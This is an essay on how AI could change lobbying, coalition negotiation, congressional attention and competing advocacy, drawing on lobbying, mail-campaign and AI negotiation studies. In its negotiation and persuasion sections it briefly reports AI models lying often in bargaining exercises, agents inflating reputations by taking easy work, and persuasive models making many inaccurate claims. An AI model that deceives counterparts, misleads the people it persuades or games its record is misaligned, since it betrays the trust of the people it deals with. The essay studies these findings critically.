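Lobbying leaves few useful examples for training a model. US lobbying firms must report their clients, what each paid, the issues covered, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists involved. The reports don't show what anyone said or promised. A lobbyist may do a senator's aide a favour that neither writes down, and have it returned three years later on an unrelated bill. Firms could record their own meetings to train a model, but a legislator who knew about the recording would probably say less. Models can also practise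 on one another, but these simulations lack the real favours that lobbyists and legislators owe each other.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

The best evidence on the value of relationships comes from lobbyists who lost one. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied former congressional aides who had become lobbyists, and measured what happened to their revenue when the politician they had worked for left office. The model, in simplified form, is

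$$\log R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta P_{it} + \text{controls}$$

where $R_{it}$ is the value of the contracts lobbyist $i$ worked on in half-year $t$, and $P_{it}$ is the number of the lobbyist's former bosses still in Congress. The term $\alpha_i$ captures whatever stays constant about the lobbyist, such as talent, so $\beta$ measures the effect of the connection.

When a senator left office, lobbyists who had been the senator's aides lost 24% of their revenue, or about $182,000 a year for a typical practice. Their revenue hadn't been declining beforehand, and it was still about 20% lower three years later. In a 2011 draft by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, the fall was 36% if the senator had served on the Finance Committee and 31% for Appropriations, but there was no detectable fall if the senator had served on neither. The aides' knowledge of policy and procedure didn't change when the senator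 left, so the connection itself must have been worth a lot.

The study covers only former aides, and only 88 of them had worked for a senator who then left office. It also measures what clients paid, which shows that they expected influence but not that they got it. A retired senator presumably still trusts a former aide, so clients were paying for trust only as long as it came with access to power. The lobbyists kept about three quarters of their revenue after the senator left, though some of that may have come from their other connections.

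*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) covers the whole federal lobbying industry from 1999 to 2008, about 37,000 people. It counts a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign. When politicians changed committees, many connected lobbyists followed them to the new issues. If lobbyists mainly sold expertise, a health specialist would stay in health even after a friendly legislator moved to the defence committee. A connection raised the number of new issues the two took up together by 17% to 77%, depending on the comparison. Lobbyists didn't follow politicians of the opposite party.

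Expertise mattered too. Among the lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26% of the specialists belonged to the opposite party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians will cross party lines for good information. But clients paid less for expertise than for connections. A contract brought in 3–5% more if the team included a relevant specialist, and 8–10% more if it included someone with a relevant connection. When an issue became popular, non-specialists started lobbying on it and the specialists' average revenue didn't rise. Expertise was fairly easy to replace even before AI, and a model that can brief a senator on semiconductor exports should make it even easier to replace.

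Donations are a crude measure of a relationship, since the median donation was only $500. It is also unclear why connections are valuable. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that a connected lobbyist may have earned the politician's trust, or may simply know the constituency very well. AI could learn a good deal about a constituency from polls, local news and past votes. If that knowledge accounts for much of the premium, connections will protect lobbyists from automation less than these studies seem to imply.

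An experiment on access to Congress helps separate the effect of a lobbyist's relationships from the effect of what the lobbyist's group has to offer. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, asking for a meeting with about a dozen of its local members. All these members had donated to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this to only a third of the offices, chosen at random. It told the others that the visitors were constituents.

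| Most senior person offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were much more likely to see someone important, but not detectably more likely to get a meeting at all. The top row is based on small counts, about eight of 64 offices compared with three of 127. The effect is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

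The emails followed a script and came from an organiser the offices had no particular reason to know, so an AI system could have sent every one of them. Whether people got a meeting depended on who they were, and in this experiment that meant money more than friendship. The experiment can't show what a long relationship would have added.

### Building a coalition, step by step

Besides lobbying offices, the testing bill's backers have to bring the union, the trade association and enough legislators into one coalition and keep them there. This usually takes five steps, though not always in order.

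| Step | For the testing bill | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping interests | Working out what the union, the association and each committee member want | Most of it, from public statements, votes and filings |
| Private soundings | Learning what each would accept but won't say in public | Some of it, if people are willing to confide in a model |
| Trading concessions | Exempting start-ups so that the association drops its opposition | Most of the bargaining, once people have set the limits |
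| Making promises credible | Convincing the union that its whistleblower clause won't vanish in committee | Little, because someone has to suffer if the promise is broken |
| Holding members to promises | Noticing that the association is still briefing against the bill, and making it pay | The noticing, but not the penalty |

The evidence is strongest on trading concessions. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, at a human level by combining a language model with a separate system for strategic reasoning. General-purpose models now negotiate well without being built for one game. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested them on exercises from a negotiation course at an elite American business school. One was a job offer with several terms, where both sides gain if each gives way on what it cares about less. Pairs of students achieved 87%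 of the possible joint gain on average, while pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%. In direct negotiations with students, GPT-5 did as well or better.

These exercises leave out much of what makes coalitions difficult. Each side knew exactly what every outcome was worth to it, and talks ended after six rounds. Union leaders, by contrast, may find out what they can accept only by arguing with their members. *PieArena* also found that the models lied often, at rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A successful lie in a classroom exercise has no later consequences, but a committee chair who catches a lobbyist lying may never meet with them again.

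AI can also help sound out the parties in private, at least after they have reached a deal. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, a model then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately, promised confidentiality and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted 87% of the time. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that suited both sides.

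The timing explains a lot of this success. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is open, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer has much less to lose by mentioning it. The testing bill's backers and the trade association could use the same method after settling the start-up exemption, perhaps to agree on a later start date that does the backers no harm. It would help less with the exemption itself, when both sides still have reasons to bluff. The study's participants could also paste their private instructions into the chat. A union has no such document, and some of what its leaders know about their members' limits is tacit, in Polanyi's sense. Yang and Nyarko also didn't compare the model with a human go-between.

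### When people know they are dealing with AI

Some experiments hide which offers come from AI, so they measure how well it negotiates but not whether people would accept dealing with it. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with AI available as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. Participants could not see whether an offer came from a person or a model. Groups with access to delegates produced the largest total gains, but the improvement over groups without AI was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the groups without AI came from an earlier study. Only 19% of participants said they would choose the delegate again, while 44% preferred the adviser, often because it left them in control. People may therefore keep negotiating for themselves even when a model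 would do it better.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested the opposite case, in which the screen presented some players to the others as AI but everyone was human. They put 2,234 Americans into groups of three to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left the third with nothing. In mixed groups, players presented as AI earned about 18% less per round than players presented as human (£0.73 compared with £0.88). Since all the players were people following the same rules, the difference can't come from AI bargaining badly.

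Most of the gap, about 71%, came from players with the AI label getting worse terms when they were included in a deal. The rest came from exclusion, as they were in 83.5% of the final deals, compared with 88.2% for the others. A human player facing one opponent of each kind began by offering the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. The gap showed no clear sign of shrinking over ten rounds.

An 18% penalty makes AI negotiators less attractive but doesn't rule them out. An advocacy group might accept worse terms if AI let it negotiate with 50 organisations instead of five, but it would probably send a person to negotiate a single deal that decides whether a bill passes. However, the game involved strangers and small sums, and players had no reputation outside it. Negotiators who meet for years might lose their prejudice against AI, or they might have stronger reasons to insist on a human.

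Making agents friendlier may not remove the penalty. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warmth was crucial to success in a large contest between AI negotiators. But *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to human ones.

### Promises that someone can afford to break

A promise is believable if the person making it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. In its simplest form, the condition is

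$$v \times n > g$$

where $v$ is what the relationship is worth each year, $n$ is the number of years it would otherwise last, and $g$ is the gain from breaking the promise. For a former Senate aide, the revenue study suggests that $v$ is around $182,000. If the senator has three years left in office, betraying the senator would put about $546,000 of revenue at risk. This is a rough figure, since colleagues share the contracts, but it helps explain why a senator can take a former aide's word.

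An AI agent has no business of its own to lose, but it could still build up a record of honest dealing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls such a public record reputation, and distinguishes it from trust, the private standard someone applies before relying on an agent for a particular task. The paper warns that agents can inflate their reputations by taking only easy work. A record of a thousand honoured supply contracts would give the union very little evidence of whether the bill's backers will defend the whistleblower clause when a committee chair offers them a vote in exchange for dropping it.

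Knowing who is reliable doesn't guarantee a deal either. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports on repeated negotiations among several AI agents. One model reached agreement 94.5% of the time without a system for tracking trust and 94% with one, though the high starting rate left little room for improvement. Coalition leaders would still want AI to track broken promises. But only people or organisations with something to withhold can punish those who break them, for example by withdrawing an endorsement or refusing to help with the association's next bill.

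### Whether an AI agent can borrow someone's trust

The obvious reply is that people only need to trust whoever the AI agent represents, because the agent just carries messages and offers. Legislators already make deals through aides, and unions through lawyers, because the other side trusts the person or organisation that has to keep the promise. If a respected union president sends an AI agent and honours everything it agrees to, the committee chair can rely on the deal as much as if a lawyer had negotiated it.

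Agency law supports part of this view. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that someone who delegates a negotiation gives the agent private information and the authority to bind them, and that the law expects agents to stay within that authority. Its test scenarios separate what the AI may accept alone from what it must ask about, and in 30% of them the principal tightens the limits partway through. Such changes are common in coalition politics. If the union's members turn against the start-up exemption on Tuesday and an agent agrees to it on Wednesday, the president must either anger the members or break a promise. This is a practical worry, because *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) finds that AI agents can fail when they have to turn private goals into joint action through conversation.

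Godazgar and colleagues ran a limited test of the reply by describing some of the "AI" players as independent agents and others as delegates acting for a human. The penalty was £0.160 per round for the first group and £0.148 for the second. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, although the data can't quite rule out a modest benefit from having a human principal. So having a human principal isn't enough to earn an agent equal treatment. But the principals were anonymous people with no record of keeping promises. A fair test would use principals whom the other players already trust, and vary only whether a person or an AI speaks for them.

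The lobbying studies suggest a limit to how far an AI agent could rely on an organization's reputation. When a senator retires, a trade association's reputation doesn't change, but the senator's former aide becomes less valuable to it as a lobbyist. Clients hire former aides because their own name isn't enough to get them access. An AI agent speaking for the association could draw only on the standing the association already has.

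A lobbyist whom 20 offices trust might use an AI agent to prepare every meeting, answer routine questions and exchange draft amendments on their behalf. The lobbyist would then appear in person only to make or confirm a promise. One lobbyist could do work that now takes three, until the offices began to feel that they were dealing mostly with software. Personal trust would still be necessary, but fewer people would be paid for it. Newcomers would be in the weakest position, because they would have no established trust for an AI to draw on and less of the routine contact through which people get to know one another. Even an established lobbyist can lose their advantage quickly if voters remove the senator it depends on.

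## Policymakers' attention when analysis is cheap, and what earlier technologies did to it

Even a lobbyist trusted by 20 offices gets only a little of each office's time, and AI can make briefs cheaper without giving legislators more time to read them. The economist Herbert Simon described this problem in 1971, writing that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." In extracts reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015), he compares information to rabbits. Where there are many rabbits, lettuce is scarce because they eat it, and where there is a lot of information, attention is scarce because reading uses it up.

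Simon also pointed out that readers bear most of the cost of information. He told friends to work out what The New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it. As an invented example, suppose a brief on the testing bill costs $20,000 to write, and 100 staffers each spend half an hour reading it at $60 an hour. Reading costs $3,000, or 13% of the total. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $200, reading still costs $3,000, which is now 94% of the total. Writing is a hundred times cheaper, but the total cost has fallen only about sevenfold, from $23,000 to $3,200.

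### How legislatures ration attention

In *The Politics of Attention*, the political scientists Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that agencies, interest groups, think tanks and academics usually press information on legislators who didn't ask for it, so the hard part is deciding what to ignore. Legislators had this problem long before chatbots. Economists, by contrast, often treat information as something people have to search for and pay for.

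Jones and Baumgartner trace the shortage of attention to the limits of human short-term memory. People can think about only a few things at a time, so they take problems one after another. A legislature partly escapes this limit because its committees can work on different issues at once. But the issues that leave committee then compete for a much smaller number of places on the whole chamber's agenda. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024) calls this narrowing the "serial shift". Even if every committee had a perfect brief on its own bill, the bills could still have to wait for floor time.

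This makes the response to new information uneven. Legislators tend to neglect a problem for years and then overreact once angry voters, determined advocates or a disaster bring it to their attention. How bad a problem has to get before they act depends on what else is happening. Evidence that an AI model deceived its testers might lead to a hearing in a quiet month but to nothing during a war. Advocates have therefore had good reason to keep finished proposals ready for when people want them. If AI can write a decent proposal overnight, everyone will have one ready, and the advantage will go to the advocates a committee calls first.

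The supply of policymakers' attention grows slowly, if at all. The law fixes the number of members, and no member can sit in two hearings at once. Staff numbers are more flexible, but each member pays staff from a fixed allowance that also covers travel, communications and office expenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Media in Congress*. Hiring an AI policy specialist means spending less on something else. Congress can raise the budget, as it has for its drafting lawyers, but they are still struggling with AI-drafted bills. New staff also need years to become senior aides whose advice a member will act on.

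### Telegrams, postcards and email

In 1935, while Congress was considering a bill to break up the big electricity companies, members received what a U.S. Senate history calls a "blizzard" of telegrams protesting against it. Senator Hugo Black, who was investigating the companies' lobbyists, suspected that they had organised the protest. The manager of a telegraph office in Warren, Pennsylvania, told his committee that a utility company's representative had written the messages himself, copied names from a city directory onto 1,300 of them and paid to send them, according to United Press Association's *Utility Companies*. Time reports that the representative admitted sending hundreds of telegrams without authorisation.

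Telegrams still cost money, so only a rich sponsor could pay for a campaign on this scale. The representative used a directory instead of persuading 1,300 people to agree with him. One man could do that, so the campaign can't have created many jobs for organisers, but it did create the job of checking whether the senders were real.

Computers later made it cheap to print postcards and letters that supporters only had to sign. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress’ Mailbag* reported that by the late 1980s at least half of all mail to Congress came from organised campaigns. Mail to the House grew from 47.7 million pieces in 1977 to 180 million in 1986. While the Senate considered Robert Bork's Supreme Court nomination, senators' weekly mail rose from 900,000 pieces to 2.6 million, and the Senate mail room hired 13 temporary workers to help its staff of 61.

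The House was soon in worse trouble. In 1989, letters sat in a basement for about a week before anyone could deliver them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Problem That's Really in the Mail*. The House hired more people to clear the backlog, but the sorting room was so full that they had nowhere to work. One congressman asked his constituents to telephone instead.

Members' offices counted the campaign mail and then mostly disregarded it. Senator Howell Heflin of Alabama received more than 50,000 cards and letters about Robert Bork's Supreme Court nomination, many from outside the state. An aide said they had practically no effect on his vote. Some signers hardly knew what they had signed. One had sent a card about protecting the shoe industry, and when the senator replied, he wrote back that he was only 12 and didn't get to think about foreign policy.

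Mass mail did sometimes work. In 1983 banks gave their customers postcards protesting a new system for withholding tax on interest and dividends, and Congress received an estimated 22 million of them. Congress repealed the law before it took effect, although President Reagan and the leaders of both parties wanted to keep it. Heflin's aide remembered no mail on the other side. Unlike the organiser of an ordinary postcard campaign, the banks also had millions of customers with money at stake. So volume can matter, particularly when legislators have heard little else about an issue and believe the people behind the cards care.

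Email let people write to Congress without paying for a stamp. The Los Angeles Times article *They've Got Mail but Can't Answer It* reports that Congress received 80 million emails in 2000 and that some Senate offices were getting 55,000 a month. By 2004 Congress was receiving 200.4 million messages a year by email, web form and post, four times the 1995 figure. *Communicating with Congress* (Fitch and Goldschmidt, 2005) attributes all of the growth to the internet, but it had no totals for faxes or telephone calls, which advocacy groups also used.

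| Year | What the count covers | Millions of items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Mail to the House | 14.5 | Los Angeles Times |
| 1977 | Mail to the House | 47.7 | Los Angeles Times |
| 1986 | Mail to the House | 180 | Los Angeles Times |
| 1988 | Mail to the House | 156.6 | Los Angeles Times |
| 1995 | Post to both chambers | Almost 53 | Congressional Research Service |
| 2004 | Post and internet, both chambers | 200.4 | Fitch and Goldschmidt |
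| 2011 | Post and email, both chambers | More than 300 | Congressional Research Service |

The apparent sharp drop between 1988 and 1995 is probably due to a change in what people counted, so the first four rows aren't comparable with the last three. Growth within each group is very large.

### What happened to the jobs

Congress didn't hire in proportion. By 2005, the number of staff in members' own offices had stayed about the same since the late 1970s, according to Fitch and Goldschmidt. In a survey that they acknowledge wasn't representative, 73% of office managers said they spent more time on constituents' messages than two years earlier, and half of senior managers had shifted resources to the task. Staff complained that they were doing more work on less substantial messages and had little time left for legislation, according to Nextgov's *Your inbox is full* (2005).

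Roll Call (2011) reports that one Ohio congressman's office created a "director of constituent correspondence" equal in rank to its legislative director. Entry-level staff usually handle the mail, but here the ease of sending messages had created a senior job, in correspondence rather than policy.

Mail already took between 50% and 60% of congressional staff's time in the late 1980s. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises members' offices, has since said that mail takes up half of all resources in many offices, and that offices have handled it in largely the same way for 40 years. Offices can't have quadrupled the hours they spent on mail between 1995 and 2004, because their staff didn't have that many hours, so each message must have received less attention.

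Letters to Congress fell to fewer than 22 million in 2011, and the cost of Congress's outgoing official mail dropped from more than $113 million in 1988 to $8.3 million in 2015, partly because of reforms unrelated to email. But members also used the new technology to send far more messages. Between 2009 and 2015, House members sent hundreds of millions of mass communications in most quarters, while their earlier postal mailings had never reached 60 million.

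Campaign databases brought back the problem from 1935, because an organisation with a membership list could generate a message in every member's name. Half of the congressional staff in Fitch and Goldschmidt's survey believed that identical messages were sent without the constituents' knowledge or consent, and another quarter weren't sure. Nearly nine in ten wanted a way to tell whether a constituent had sent a message or an organisation had generated it from a list.

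Congressional staff looked for signs of effort in the messages they received. Only 3% said that identical postal letters would have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member, compared with 44% for individual letters. The National Right to Life Committee had worked this out by the 1980s and asked its supporters to write in their own words. Its legislative director thought one handwritten paragraph might count for as much as ten form letters. Printing, databases and email had made copying and delivery almost free, but someone still had to compose a personal letter, so it remained a fairly good sign that the sender cared.

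### Letters that nobody wrote

Language models can write the personal letter too. Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would notice, and they describe the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they had undergraduates write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. They then trained GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, on those letters and had it write new ones. A program sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

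Legislators answered the AI's letters almost as often as the students', with a gap of only about two percentage points. Response rates were practically identical on gun control and health. On education the AI's letters did slightly better, though that could be chance, while on policing, reproductive rights and taxes they did about four points worse. If half of the emails were of each kind and the replies were independent, the standard error of the overall gap is at most

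$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{16{,}199} + \frac{0.25}{16{,}199}} \approx 0.0056$$

or about 0.6 percentage points. Offices therefore probably did treat the AI's letters slightly worse, but not by enough to protect them from a determined sender.

Some of the letters contained mistakes that showed a model had written them. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father. Another began as a gun owner's defence of gun rights but did not keep to that position. Current models rarely make such mistakes, so the small gap would probably be smaller today.

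However, a reply is weak evidence of influence, because an office can send a standard answer without telling the legislator anything. The students' letters weren't genuine appeals from constituents either, so the experiment compares two kinds of invented letter. It shows that an office can't easily tell personal letters from imitations, but each legislator received only four or five emails, so it doesn't show how an office would respond to 50,000 imitations in a week. Going by the earlier campaigns, the office would probably give personal letters less weight, and people who still write their own would lose influence.

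Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings, and that software could help filter the mail. They cite detectors with an accuracy close to 90%, but even at that accuracy many of the flagged letters could be genuine. Suppose AI wrote 100 of an office's 1,000 letters, and the detector is right nine times in ten about both kinds. It will flag 90 of the AI's letters and 90 of the 900 that people wrote, so half of the flagged letters will be from people. A constituent who uses a chatbot to tidy up a real complaint may also get flagged. Detecting AI text doesn't establish whether a letter comes from a real voter who means it, which is what an office mostly wants to know.

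Offices can use AI to write their replies too. A junior aide described in the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) had to answer between 500 and more than 2,000 letters a week, for a member from a state where she had never lived. In a 40-hour week, that leaves about five minutes per letter at 500 letters and just over one minute at 2,000, and she often sent a generic reply. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch in which people judged standard replies, AI-assisted replies and replies written entirely by AI. It concludes that AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive.

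Answering constituent mail is probably the congressional job that AI could take over most completely. But if one model writes the letter and another answers it, the legislator may learn nothing about what voters want. The Brennan Center cites three specialists in modernising Congress who hope that such exchanges will lead offices to reconsider what constituent mail is for.

### Floods of public comments

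Federal agencies have a similar problem when they invite comments on proposed rules. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Kreps and Kriner write that an organised campaign against net neutrality generated more than eight million of them, and that one college student who supported net neutrality used a script to submit seven million.

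That was done without AI, and the fakes were easy to spot. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. Removing the duplicates would still have left about 1.3 million comments. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 11 years to read them. With a language model, the student could have made all seven million different, so removing duplicates would not have caught them.

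An agency is supposed to weigh the arguments in comments, not count them, so a large volume of invented support shouldn't sway it directly, but it can still keep staff from noticing the one comment that identifies a real flaw in the rule. Bridget Dooling and Mark Febrizio, quoted by the Brennan Center, predicted in 2023 that commenters and agencies would end up in an AI "arms race", and warned that more comments don't necessarily produce better rules. Less than a year later, the Brennan Center found a company advertising software that could email a dozen congressional staffers, with a one-page brief attached, without the lobbyist typing anything. An agency enforcing the testing bill could get thousands of plausible technical objections to its draft rules, and an engineer would have to spend time dismissing each one.

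### A think tank that publishes less

If readers' attention is the scarce resource, a think tank could respond by writing less. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace once printed reports on subjects like nuclear proliferation and dropped them off at Senate office buildings, where people wanted them because good overviews were hard to find. Funders now hint that AI should let its nearly 300 researchers produce more, but Dan Baer, its interim president, said in August 2026 that he suspected they should produce less.

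He divides Carnegie's past output into three layers: short commentaries and explainers at the bottom, research that organised others' findings in the middle, and a small top layer of new work. He expects the lower two to shrink a great deal, because a model can already generate an explainer on, say, the obstacles to peace in the Balkans. That would leave fieldwork, challenges to conventional wisdom, and ways of organising a complicated problem so that a busy reader can think about it.

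Researchers would also spend more of their time finding the officials who need a piece of work, explaining it to them, and telling them what an AI summary had oversimplified or missed. Baer thinks this will favour "charismatic intellectuals" over solitary scholars, and admits that Carnegie hasn't usually hired for that. He also expects small, well-run workshops to become more important because people develop ideas together there, which a model's summary can't replace.

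Baer calls all of this intuition, says he isn't confident in it and offers no data. He also runs an institution that benefits if experts stay in demand. But the argument that explainers have lost most of their value doesn't depend on optimism about Carnegie, and it matches what other think tanks say about their own work.

The proposal to publish less is harder to put into practice. One institute's restraint saves its readers very little time if 50 others double their output. Baer also wants each important paper to come with op-eds, videos and media appearances, so Carnegie could publish half as many reports and still take up just as much of the public's attention. Officials can also use only a limited number of guides. A senator who can spare an hour a month for AI policy won't find a second hour just because twice as many experts can explain it well.

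### Letting AI do the reading

The best argument that the shortage of attention is temporary is that officials might not need human guides if AI could do their reading. Britain's Consult tool already sorts responses to consultations. According to the Brennan Center, Italy's parliament uses AI to group similar amendments, and a Brazilian system called Ulysses helps legislators sort through public comments on bills. An AI reader would be a big improvement for someone like the former congressional aide who recalled that, before a vote, she often had time only to search for the bill's topic online and look for credible sources.

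Simon gave a test for whether such a system helps. It saves attention only if it takes in more information that people would otherwise have had to read than it gives them back, or, as he put it, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". Let $g$ be the factor by which the incoming material grows and $c$ the factor by which the system condenses it. Then

$$\text{new reading load} = \text{old reading load} \times \frac{g}{c}$$

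An office that gets 100 ten-page briefs a month has 1,000 pages to read. If AI condenses each brief to a page, that falls to 100 pages. But if AI also makes briefs easier to write and the number rises to 1,000, the office again has 1,000 pages to read. A system that merged repeated arguments would help much more. If the 1,000 briefs contained only 40 distinct arguments, and each took a page to summarize, staff would have 40 pages to read, and another thousand copies of the same arguments wouldn't add any.

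So AI could ease the bottleneck on reading, perhaps a lot, but it does less to ease the bottleneck on decisions. Members would still have to choose which of the 40 arguments to act on, and the bill would still wait for floor time. Better reading may even give them more to decide. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Baumgartner and Jones' newest book* uses the term "paradox of search" for a problem the pair describe in a later book. Policymakers who don't look for problems miss important ones, while those who search thoroughly find new problems that might each need a government programme. If an AI found ten neglected risks in a pile of agency reports, the committee would have ten more things to consider.

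Someone also has to decide what the AI should treat as important. Jones and Baumgartner point out that choosing between problems means combining information from many sources and weighting each one. Suppose an office receives 900 similar letters from union members and one memo showing that the testing bill's definition of "developer" leaves out a major company. A system that ranks arguments by how often they appear will put the memo last, while one that ranks them by how much new information they add will put it first and might mention the union in a single line. Either ranking reflects someone's judgment about what matters, but a staffer who reads only the summary may not realise that.

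Influence would then move toward the people who select the model, write its instructions and control which documents it can search. This is especially awkward for AI policy, because the chatbots approved for use in the House come from companies that the testing bill would regulate. Even without deliberate interference by the company, a model might have learned a more optimistic view of AI testing than a critic would accept. Baer expects officials to want assurance that the models' owners haven't distorted what the officials read, and sees providing it as work for trusted experts. A legislature could also run models from two competing companies and have staff read a random sample of the original documents, which would take much less time than reading everything.

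Advocates would have to adapt too. If a committee's model reads every submission, clear evidence in an obscure PDF could matter more than a well-known author or a glossy cover, and small groups might get a fairer hearing. Advocates might also learn to write whatever the model ranks highly. Baer raises the opposite possibility, that Carnegie might keep some of its research out of the models and deliver it in person, though he stops short of recommending this. It could work with officials who already call Carnegie, but any office that starts by asking a chatbot wouldn't find the research.

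### Limiting what comes in

Institutions can also protect attention with rules. Simon's father taught him never to sign anything in front of a salesman, because a fast talker can make an argument sound right until the listener finds the flaw the next day. A committee could similarly refuse to vote on an amendment within two days of receiving it.

A stricter rule would limit how many letters a legislature accepts from each constituent, but not how many constituents write. A campaign could get around the limit by using other people's names, as the utility company's representative did in 1935. The legislature would also have to explain to voters why it was refusing some of their letters.

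Technical alignment research also faces a shortage of attention, because AI that makes papers easier to write doesn't give researchers more time to read them. Research has one advantage where a computer can check the result, since nobody has to read a proof line by line to know that it holds. But judging whether a new model is safe to release still takes an expert's time, and a company or government would trust few experts to make that judgement.

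## Whether automated lobbying by safety advocates and by industry cancels out

Advocates compete for legislators' limited attention. If AI helps the testing bill's backers find wavering committee members and write to each of them, it can do the same for a trade association that opposes the bill. The value of automating advocacy therefore depends on what opponents do, much more than the value of automating research does. A discovery about why models deceive their testers stays useful even if a rival laboratory makes discoveries faster.

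### A model of rival lobbying

Economists often describe such rivalries with a contest model, a formula that gives each rival's chance of winning from the effort that all of them spend. A common version for two sides is

$$p = \frac{x^r}{x^r + y^r}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the bill's backers win, $x$ is their effort and $y$ is their opponents' effort. The exponent $r$ sets how much an advantage in effort improves a side's chance of winning. If $r$ is zero, each side has a 50% chance regardless of effort, and if $r$ is one, each side's chance equals its share of the total effort.

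Suppose the backers have one lobbyist, the association has four, and $r$ is one. The backers then win 20% of the time. If AI makes every lobbyist ten times as productive, the efforts become 10 and 40. Committee staff receive ten times as many briefs, but the backers still win 20% of the time.

AI helps the smaller side if it adds the same amount of effort to both. A cheap subscription that tracks every bill and amendment might do the work of five people for any group that buys it, and a second subscription would add nothing. If both sides buy it, their efforts rise from 1 and 4 to 6 and 9, and the backers' chance doubles from 20% to 40%.

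AI could also change $r$. A committee with time to hear both sides may give some weight to each, but a chair who will read only one proposed amendment may take the better-prepared one. If $r$ rises from one to two, the backers' chance falls to 1/17, or about 6%, even if neither side changes its effort.

Even when the efforts cancel out, a group can't safely ignore AI. With $r$ at one and a tenfold gain from AI, the backers' chances are:

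| | Association without AI | Association with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Backers without AI | 20% | 2% |
| Backers with AI | 71% | 20% |

The backers and the association each do better with AI, whatever the other does. An early lead could be very valuable if the vote comes before the other side catches up.

The model also bears on premise 3, that human effort is worth most where AI can't replace it. Before AI, hiring a second lobbyist raises the backers' chance from 20% to 33%. Once both sides have used AI to multiply their effort by ten, an extra lobbyist who works without AI raises it from 20% to only about 22%. A person whose work AI can match therefore adds little to an automated contest. A lobbyist whom a senator trusts may still add a lot, but the formula can't show this because it treats all effort as interchangeable. The formula also assumes one side wins outright, whereas many bills end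 in compromise.

### From form letters to persuasion

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) used an OpenAI model to do two of a lobbyist's routine jobs. The model read a summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its business, and decided whether the bill was relevant to the company. If so, it wrote a letter to the bill's sponsor. It judged relevance correctly in 75.1% of 485 cases, only about 20 cases more than if it had answered "no" every time (70.9%). But the previous model had scored 52.2%.

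The model's letters also needed revision. Its first draft for a drug company supported a bill to make the government negotiate drug prices. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to present them as serving broader purposes, and the next draft was closer to what a lobbyist would send. He thought cheaper lobbying might help nonprofits and citizens more than rich organisations, but added that campaign donations arguably have more influence than any of the tasks he tested.

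Automated help with lobbying is now easy to get, from ordinary chatbots or from software that emails briefs to congressional staffers. Safety advocates and industry can both buy these tools, so neither is likely to keep a lead just by having them.

The evidence on how well AI persuades the public is much better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. In each conversation a model argued for one position, and people rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

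Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and many of those claims were wrong. The most persuasive set-ups made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. This means they made six to seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. However, telling a model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Safety advocates who insist on accuracy may therefore lose little persuasiveness, as long as fact-checking doesn't leave them with far fewer claims to use.

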